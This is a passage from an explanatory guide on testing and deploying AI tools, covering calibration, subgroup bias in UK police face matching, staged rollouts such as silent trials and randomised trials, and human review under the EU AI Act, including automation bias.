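If anyone will use the scores as probabilities, the hospital must also test calibration. Ardic and Dinc recommend several measures. The simplest is the ratio of observed to expected cases. Suppose the tool's probabilities for 7,700 ordinary scans add up to 550 expected bleeds, but only 385 occur. The ratio is 0.7, so the tool overstates the risk on average. The average can look right even when high scores are too high and low scores too low, so testers also fit a line relating actual risk to predicted risk, both expressed as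 log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

Bleeding is far more common in an enriched sample than in practice, so the testers have to weight the scans before they calculate any of this. With 385 scans that show bleeding and 385 that don't, each scan with bleeding represents 2.6 of the year's scans and each one without represents about 49.

### Splitting the results by group and site

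The hospital should repeat the counts for each age group, sex, scanner and department, and report an interval with each result. The vendor in the earlier example reported that the first setting marked 96 of 120 bleeds in patients over 80. The interval is 72% to 86%, so 120 bleeds are enough to show that this setting falls below the 90% limit. If the second setting marked 112 of the same 120, the interval would be about 87% to 97% and the tool would pass the rule suggested above.

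When the hospital compares many groups, some will look bad by chance. If it tests 20 groups for a difference at the usual 5% level and the tool works equally well for all of them, it should still expect about one apparent failure. It can check an apparent failure on new scans before acting, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

The tool may also fail on a group of cases that no field in the records identifies. Suppose 150 of the year's 1,000 bleeds are thin layers along the inside of the skull, and the tool finds only 90 of them. It finds 810 of the other 850, so overall sensitivity is still 90%. Splitting the results by age, sex or scanner may not reveal the problem. To find it, the deployer needs to have a radiologist look through the missed scans for anything they have in common, then collect more scans of that type and test the tool on them. This is slow, but a year's scans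 contain only 100 misses, and a sample will contain fewer.

### Unusual and damaged inputs

An ordinary sample may contain no scans with missing slices, metal implants or heavy motion blur, but the tool will eventually receive all of these. The hospital can collect or create a few dozen examples, including scans that should never reach the tool, such as a child's head or an adult's knee. These examples test whether the tool rejects an unsuitable input or gives a confident answer anyway. A clear error message is usually a good result, because staff then know to ignore the tool.

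Testers can look for shortcuts in a similar way. They can cover the text in the corner of a brain scan, crop its border or add the noise of a different scanner, and check whether the score changes even though the brain is the same. For an applicant-ranking tool, they can submit the same CV twice with only the name changed. If the rank changes consistently across a few hundred pairs, the employer has found a problem without needing to know which applicant was best. But passing these tests shows only that the tool doesn't use the clues the testers thought to check.

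### The UK's tests of police face matching

British police try to identify suspects by comparing images, such as a picture from a shop camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the matching software. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, whose *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results.

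The test used 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Their pictures included custody-style portraits, phone and camera photographs, and selfies. The laboratory built a reference database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait was not, so any result in the second set was a false match.

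When the software returned its best matches however weak they were, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it then also returns matches for every person who isn't in the database. Police can limit this by setting a match threshold, a minimum similarity score. The table shows its effect.

| Match threshold | True matches found, everyone | True matches found, Black men | False matches, everyone | False matches, white women | False matches, Black women |
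|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the software found nearly the same share of true matches in every ethnic group, but the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so a tester who looked at ethnicity and sex only separately would have missed the highest rate. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software found 97.9% of true matches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people.

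The figure for Black women is less precise than one might expect from thousands of searches, because it comes from 60 women with about ten searches each. The laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. If the roughly 600 searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points. It is larger, presumably because a face that causes one false match tends to cause others.

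A false match mainly harms the person whose custody photograph is returned, who may become a suspect. Who is wrongly matched also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women were 37% of the people wrongly ranked first. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers, their share fell to 9% and white men's share rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. This is true of the shares, but Black women made up only about 1% of those arrests, so 9% is still disproportionate. The actual share may also differ because the real database, unlike the test database, is not balanced between groups.

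Operational searches also differ from the test in ways that probably make them harder. The volunteers' faces were large and generally well posed, whereas a shop camera often captures a small face from above. The real database is about a hundred times larger, which gives each search many more chances of a false match. The laboratory did not test the officers who review the results.

### What the police and the Home Office did next

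Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

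That drop was in potential matches, and nobody seems to have reported how many of the lost ones were correct. Perhaps most of those were false, since in the laboratory even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches, or perhaps true matches score much lower on poor camera images. Forces could have found out by testing the system on their own cases, as the hospital would. They could have rerun searches from solved cases, where they already knew the person's identity, at both thresholds.

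The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use, but the Home Office's summary suggests that it is about 0.80 or lower. According to the summary, the operational setting finds over 99% of true matches, and in the laboratory's results that required a threshold in this range. False matches differed widely between groups at those thresholds, yet the summary describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

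The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing. The police reissued their training and guidance on checking matches by eye, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of this database, although nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes a later case, in which police arrested a man for a burglary committed 100 miles away.

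The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In the laboratory's tests, it had settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups, according to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025). By November 2026, ministers had gone further and described the algorithm as "without bias" in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Forces can start using it in 2027. In the same announcement, ministers promised a law requiring independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order against a force that breaks the rules.

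The tests cannot show that a system is "without bias". The laboratory's report on the older software counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. A difference is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance alone. A small test can miss a large difference, so a system is more likely to pass if its testers recruit fewer people. A better criterion would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require enough volunteers to rule out a larger one.

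Results also apply only to the version and settings tested. The police database ran version 5.5 of the Cognitec software when 5.9 was current, and the company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). A threshold chosen for one product can't be carried over to another, because each algorithm has its own scale of scores. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* explains that campaigners found Essex Police had justified a threshold of 0.6 for its live cameras with the laboratory's tests of another company's system. The force later paused the cameras after academics found them significantly more likely to identify Black people, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds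 racial bias*.

### When fairness measures conflict

A hospital might want the tool to find the same share of bleeds, raise false alarms at the same rate, and give equally reliable marks in every age group. If bleeding is more common in one group, an imperfect tool can't do all three.

Suppose patients over 80 account for 3,000 of the 20,000 scans and 300 of the 1,000 bleeds, and a new version of the tool has 90% sensitivity and specificity in both age groups. Among the older patients, it marks 270 bleeds and raises 270 false alarms, so half its marks are right. Among the younger patients, it marks 630 bleeds and raises 1,630 false alarms, so only 28% are right. For half the marks to be right among younger patients too, the vendor would have to cut false alarms in that group to 630 without lowering sensitivity. The false-alarm rate for younger patients would then be 3.9%, compared with 10%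 for older patients.

The general relation follows from the definitions. If p is the prevalence in a group and PPV the positive predictive value,

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

When p differs between two groups, a tool with equal sensitivity and equal PPV in both must have different false-alarm rates, unless it raises no false alarms or detects no real cases. Better software makes the gaps smaller, but a deployer still has to decide which one matters most. The hospital has good reason to put equal sensitivity first, since a missed bleed is the error that kills. For police searches, there is a strong case for putting equal false-match rates first, because false matches affect people who may have done nothing wrong. The deployer should make this choice when it sets the pass marks, because after the test it is easy to pick whichever measure the tool happened to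 satisfy.

### Why benchmark scores do not replace a local test

Suppose a town council wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit, and the model behind it has excellent scores on public benchmarks. The scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but benchmark questions are usually clear and have known answers, while a worried tenant may leave out the fact that decides the case. The council's rules may be missing from the benchmark, or may have changed since the model's training ended. Some benchmark questions may have been in the training text, so the model may have answered them from memory. The benchmarks also test the model alone, while the council will use it with its own instructions and a search of its own documents, either of which can introduce errors.

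The council can test the whole system on 300 real questions from its call records, after removing personal details. Benefits officers write down what a correct answer must contain and which mistakes could make someone lose money or their home. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the testers run every question several times to see how stable the answers are. As with the volunteers' photographs, these repeats do not count as extra questions. The testers should add some misspelt questions, some in other languages, and some that the chatbot should pass to a person. A second model can do the first round of marking if officers check a random sample of its judgements.

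If the chatbot makes no serious mistakes on the 300 questions, the true rate could still be about 1%. With an error rate p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 questions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/300. A council that receives 40,000 questions a year could therefore be giving up to 400 seriously wrong answers after a perfect test. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so it takes more questions to find and measure the ones that remain. The council can get more from its officers' time by concentrating on questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as those about income limits, deadlines and evictions.

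## Trying the system with its users before full release

The council's chatbot could pass its test on 300 questions and still leave tenants no better informed. A tenant at home has to decide what to mention, answer any follow-up questions and work out which part of a long reply applies. The council can only learn how well tenants manage this by watching some of them use the chatbot.

### Accurate models, poor results

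In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for medical advice. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group. People in the control group could use anything they normally would, and most used a search engine or the National Health Service website.

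| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Better than people using a model (1.76 times the odds) | No significant difference from people using a model |

Information got lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. On average, people had to choose from about two suggestions, only a third of which were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

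Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it contained any condition on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Nobody in the study was ill. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that written scenarios are not enough and researchers should recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms at home as they occur.

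The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's chatbots, but the study also tested two cheaper substitutes for trials with real users, and neither reliably predicted how those users would do. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. When a language model simulated the patient, it chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and its results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. The council should be wary of using a second model to simulate tenants instead of testing with real ones.

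### Five stages

A deployer can introduce a system in stages so that early mistakes affect few people or none. The hospital's plan for showing marks before the reading might look like this.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated use on old scans | Whether radiologists find more bleeds with the marks | How they read at four in the morning with a queue | They miss more of the unmarked bleeds than they did unaided |
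| Silent trial on live scans | Whether the tool works with the hospital's scanners and network, and how fast | Any effect on staff, who do not see the marks | Sensitivity falls below the pass mark, or marks often arrive late |
| Limited pilot | Practical faults, workarounds, whether staff use the marks at all | Rare harms; whether patients do better than before | The tool contributes to one serious injury, or emergency doctors act on marks before the report |
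| Randomised or stepped comparison | Whether diagnoses or outcomes improve | Very rare harms; the effect of later versions | The results cannot rule out an increase in missed bleeds larger than the limit set beforehand |
| Full release | Rare failures, and habits that take months to form | What would have happened without the tool | Any of the pilot's stopping results, after which radiologists go back to reading unaided |

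The stages can run in a different order. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of tools for choosing heart drugs, puts the silent trial before any study with clinicians. The hospital could also run the first two stages at the same time, since radiologists can practise on old scans while the tool runs unseen on new ones.

### Simulated use

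Simulated use is most informative when it includes cases that the system gets wrong. A random sample of 200 head scans would contain only about one bleed that the tool leaves unmarked, so the hospital has to add more such scans, but not so many that radiologists start to distrust every clear result. Each radiologist can read the same scans twice, several weeks apart, once with the marks and once without.

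*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Forty-six doctors made 736 pairs of decisions on dermatology questions with help from a language model. They were not told in the invitation that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also followed some of the wrong answers. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would have missed these new errors.

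Users can also change a model's input. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, studied S-Detect, a program that classifies thyroid lumps as possibly benign or possibly malignant. In earlier studies, very experienced operators made the scans and picked the best image. In this experiment, eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine senior doctors each scanned the same five patients at a Copenhagen hospital. For each patient, they assessed the lump, chose an image for the program, read its result and assessed the lump again.

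The program did not help the operators, whose assessments led to the right biopsy recommendation 69.8% of the time before they saw its result and 69.2% afterwards. They changed 11 recommendations, four for the better and seven for the worse. The program's accuracy averaged 71.3%, but ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe.

Five patients can prove very little, however many people scan them. Only one had cancer, and the program recognised it in 15% of the scans, which may reflect that particular lump more than the program's general sensitivity. The experts recommended a biopsy for four of the five, so an operator who recommended one for every patient would have scored 80%, which is above the average. If the program had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur more than half the time.

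The range of 40% to 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because with five patients it means between two and five correct results. The program was correct in all scans of two patients, and in 90%, 55% and 15% of scans of the others. If those chances were the same for every operator, about one operator in 20 would score 40%, and one or two in 20 would score 100%. So the experiment doesn't show that some operators consistently get better results from the program. But the program can classify the same lump differently from one scan to the next, which a test on stored images can't reveal.

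Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, also warn against generalising from so few cases. They advise recording the clinician's first decision, the system's output and the final decision, so that an evaluator can count the correct decisions that clinicians changed to wrong ones because of the system, as well as the errors it helped them fix. Recording these takes almost no effort in a simulation and is worth continuing in the pilot.

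### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases and records its outputs, but the people making the decisions do not see them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that caught a complete failure. The model, developed at a children's hospital in Toronto, reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which infants will need surgery for a blockage. Its area under the curve was 0.90 on held-out images but only 0.50, the same as guessing, on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. The model flagged every one of them, so its sensitivity was 100%, and a team that checked only sensitivity could have missed the failure.

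The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and their blockages were more often on the right side, but adjusting for these differences hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The developers had trained the model on JPEG images, and the clinic's new images were PNG files. After the team converted them to JPEGs, the figure rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The surgeons never saw the faulty predictions, so no infant had an operation because of them.

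A four-week trial of the head-scan tool would cover about 1,540 scans and 77 bleeds. That is enough to expose a broken connection or a slow server, but it would measure sensitivity only to within about 7 percentage points either way, so the hospital would still depend on its earlier test for sensitivity.

Running the system silently also creates an ethical problem, because some of the recorded marks will be on bleeds that the radiologist missed. The hospital can't reasonably leave those patients untreated for the sake of the trial. A doctor outside the trial could review marked scans that the report calls clear, soon after the report is final. With the numbers used so far, that doctor would review about five scans a day and find roughly one missed bleed a week.

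*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical measures such as the area under the curve, and far fewer compared outputs with what happened to patients in the clinic. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, wants silent trials to become mandatory in medicine, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. A hospital may need permission to run a silent trial. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a silent study in the US usually qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the review board must still decide whether the system is a medical device.

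### The limited pilot

A pilot lets a few people use the system for real, with someone ready to stop it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, at a Boston clinic. One hundred patients described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live, with instructions to interrupt if someone was at risk of harm, the chat badly upset the patient, the advice could do clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No doctor needed to interrupt. After each conversation, the doctor corrected any errors with the patient.

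AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. This does not contradict the results of Bean and colleagues, which look much worse, because the 90% figure measures AMIE's list and not what patients understood or would have done without a doctor. Using a newer model that leads the conversation probably also helps.

With no interruptions in 100 conversations, the true rate of interruptions could still be about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and participants had to know English and have a computer. The pilot is good evidence that the clinic could run this arrangement safely with a doctor watching, which is the most expensive part. It is much weaker evidence that the doctor could be removed.

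Some pilots show that a system is safe but underused. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, introduced a language model in February 2024 that commented on a patient's record when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions, so Penda rebuilt it to run in the background and interrupt only for serious concerns. While testing the new version, the team found that dismissing a red alert could trigger another check and another alert. An accuracy test on finished records would not have revealed the low use or the repeated alerts.

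### Comparing use with ordinary practice

Penda then gave the rebuilt tool to half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Some of this difference may reflect fuller notes, since the tool prompts clinicians to document more. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

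The best evidence that a staged approach can succeed comes from Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In one group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, AI software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination.

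Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The trial's main measure was how many women had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, since these are the cancers that screening failed to catch. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher.

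The researchers had planned the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper end of 18% was just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that screening with the software is not much worse on this measure, but does not show that it is better. The result is still valuable because the software reduced reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

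The same paper reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. But the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 found before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would apparently have been found at a later screening or after it, and some might never have caused symptoms. The experts think the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but still small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers earlier should help many of these women, although the trial has not measured deaths.

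The trial included an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. If detection had dropped, the researchers would have learned of it years before the final result.

Large trials are slow, though, and products change. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, the main result came out in January 2026, and the software was Transpara version 1.7.0, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. A clinic that buys a later version can divide work between software and radiologists as the trial did, but it still needs a local test and a silent trial of the version it will run.

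### When a randomised trial is worth its cost

A trial is most worthwhile when a system will affect many people, could plausibly make things worse, and would be hard to withdraw once staff depend on it. The hospital must also be able to detect the effect it hopes for. Suppose radiologists find a share p₁ of bleeds without the marks and p₂ with them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

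n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

bleeds. Unaided radiologists find 95%. If the marks raised this to 99.5%, which would require radiologists to find every marked bleed and read unmarked scans as carefully as before, the trial would need about 400 bleeds in total, or five months of scans. An improvement to 98% would take 14 months to detect. An improvement to 96% would take more than 13 years, so only a large group of hospitals could study it.

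These are minimum times. A radiologist who sees marks on some scans may read the others differently, so the hospital should switch the marks on or off for whole weeks at a time, chosen at random. Readings from the same week tend to resemble each other, so the hospital would need more readings.

A hospital group can use a stepped comparison, in which every site starts without the tool and the sites adopt it one at a time, in random order, until all have it. The sites still waiting show what would have happened without it. This works badly if the vendor replaces the model partway through the comparison.

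Published trials can sometimes spare a deployer the expense of running its own, but they probably overstate how well these systems work. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials reported positive main results. Researchers and companies may be less willing to publish unfavourable results or to start trials they expect to fail.

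### What a small organisation can do

The council can find out whether its chatbot helps by testing it with far fewer than 100,000 people. It could invite residents to work through invented housing problems, half of them using the chatbot and half using the existing website and helpline, and compare how many in each group reach the right answer. If 50% succeed the old way and 70% succeed with the chatbot, about 90 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. At the £2.25 that Bean and colleagues paid each participant, the fees would come to about £400, and the test would also take a good deal of staff time. The council should recruit some residents who struggle with forms or with English, because an online panel will contain few of them.

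A small clinic can use evidence from a published study if the study tested the same version of the system, for the same task, with similar staff and patients. The quality of this evidence varies a lot between systems. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers products that analyse eye images, lists a randomised trial for one of the best-known systems but nothing stronger than a study of past images for several others. The clinic can also pool its results with nearby clinics, or measure an outcome that changes sooner than patients' health. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials that track such an early outcome, provided it is linked to the outcome that matters.

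If none of this is possible, the clinic can compare the months before and after the change. This is weaker evidence, because staff, patients and seasons change too, but it is better than none. In breast screening, two studies without random assignment found that detection rose by 17% and 18%, and the Swedish trial also found a rise, of 29%.

### The cost of waiting

If a system works, delaying its release for testing also harms people. Korom and colleagues estimate that Penda's tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year, or about 1,800 for each month of delay. The Swedish detection rates imply that a programme screening 100,000 women a year would find 140 more cancers at screening. If every tool had to pass a five-year trial, patients would have missed these benefits in the meantime, and nobody would have recorded the harm as a result of the rule.

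But these figures are available only after a comparison. Before it, the hospital knows only that the tool, at its first setting, could lead to anything from 45 more bleeds found each year to 95 more missed. A four-week silent trial therefore delays the discovery of three or four bleeds at most, and could prevent about twice as many misses if it exposes a serious fault. A second year of piloting would be much harder to defend if the first had settled the main doubts.

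A staged release also doesn't have to make everyone wait. Penda's clinicians used the first version while the company built the second, and half of them had the second during the study. The hospital can set an end date for each stage and decide in advance what early result would justify starting the next stage sooner. It should limit how often it checks the results, because repeated checks make it more likely to mistake a chance result for a real effect.

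Waiting has another drawback for the council, because tenants already have chatbots on their phones. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least monthly. If the council delays its own chatbot, some tenants will put their housing benefit questions to a general model that has not been given the council's rules. For a fair comparison, the pilot should therefore let the control group use whatever tenants use now, including general chatbots.

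## Human review of individual decisions

Once the head-scan tool is in full use, the hospital depends on its radiologists to notice the bleeds the tool misses and to dismiss its false alarms. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor a system and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Much of it is this kind of review, in which a person checks one output before anyone acts on it. The best-known reason such review fails is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

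### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, lists five things people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. The second column applies them to the hospital.

| Ability | For a radiologist reading head scans |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it misses more bleeds in patients over 80, and notice if it marks nothing all night |
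| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Know that an unmarked scan tempts a tired reader to skim |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that at the first setting only 32% of marks are right |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Report no bleeding on a marked scan without asking permission |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Turn the marks off and carry on reading unaided |

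The provider must supply a system that makes all of this possible, either by building in safeguards or by specifying measures for the deployer to take. Article 26, also in the European Commission's edition, requires the deployer to assign competent people who have training, authority and support. If a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

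The second ability in the table offers limited protection, because a person can know about automation bias and still be affected by it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. For example, the head-scan vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a night.

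### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats review of individual decisions as one layer of human oversight. One of its examples is a tool that detects bleeding on head scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers study results across many cases, and may retrain the system or change how staff use it. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces the law and the contract. One person can work in two layers, as when a radiologist overrides a mark and reports that the tool keeps making the same mistake. The systemic layer is necessary because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't tell that most of the errors fall on one group.

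Gaube and colleagues divide the reviewer's work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, a reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs the skill, authority and will to act, and some action must be feasible in the time available. An organisation can check these conditions under five headings.

A competent reviewer has to be able to do the task without the system, and that skill may fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies, which use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. Differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

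Reviewers need to see the evidence behind the system's output, and preferably some evidence that the system lacked. A benefits official who sees a score and an "approve" button, but not the claim itself, can only accept the score or guess.

Dividing a reviewer's working hours by the number of cases shows whether the reviewer has enough time for each one. An official who has to approve 120 refusals in a seven-hour day has three and a half minutes for each. If it takes 15 minutes to read a file, the official can read only 28 and has to approve the other 92 refusals without reading the files.

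Reviewers can have formal authority to override a system but little freedom to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded them for sending out more notices.

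Finally, the reviewer needs a working way to intervene. If accepting an output takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, tired staff will accept more than they should. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the checking to the other.

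### What people do when the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how much wrong advice misleads experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

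| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. They don't predict what happens in a clinic, because real products make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40 and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

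*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was systematically biased. Showing them images that explained the advice did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

Reviewers can also take the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. But if the hospital's radiologists lost the same proportion of their sensitivity on unmarked scans,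 they would find about 52 of the 100 unmarked bleeds instead of 95. The marks can help them find at most 45 more bleeds a year, so missing these 43 would cancel nearly all the benefit.

Newer studies suggest that training does not solve the problem. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given language model advice with errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given error-free advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

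Evidence from real patients is more mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report on 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians. Reviewers later judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits. Clinicians kept about 42% of those harmful recommendations out of the final notes, but 67 got through. In 118 visits, however, an existing risk was fully dealt with. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failures after 14 days.

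Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each decision can look reasonable on its own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to in a simulation. Some got advice from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. The professionals followed both kinds of advice equally often, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. Those advised by the fair AI showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These findings are a good reason for employers to spend money on a fairer tool before paying for more reviewers.

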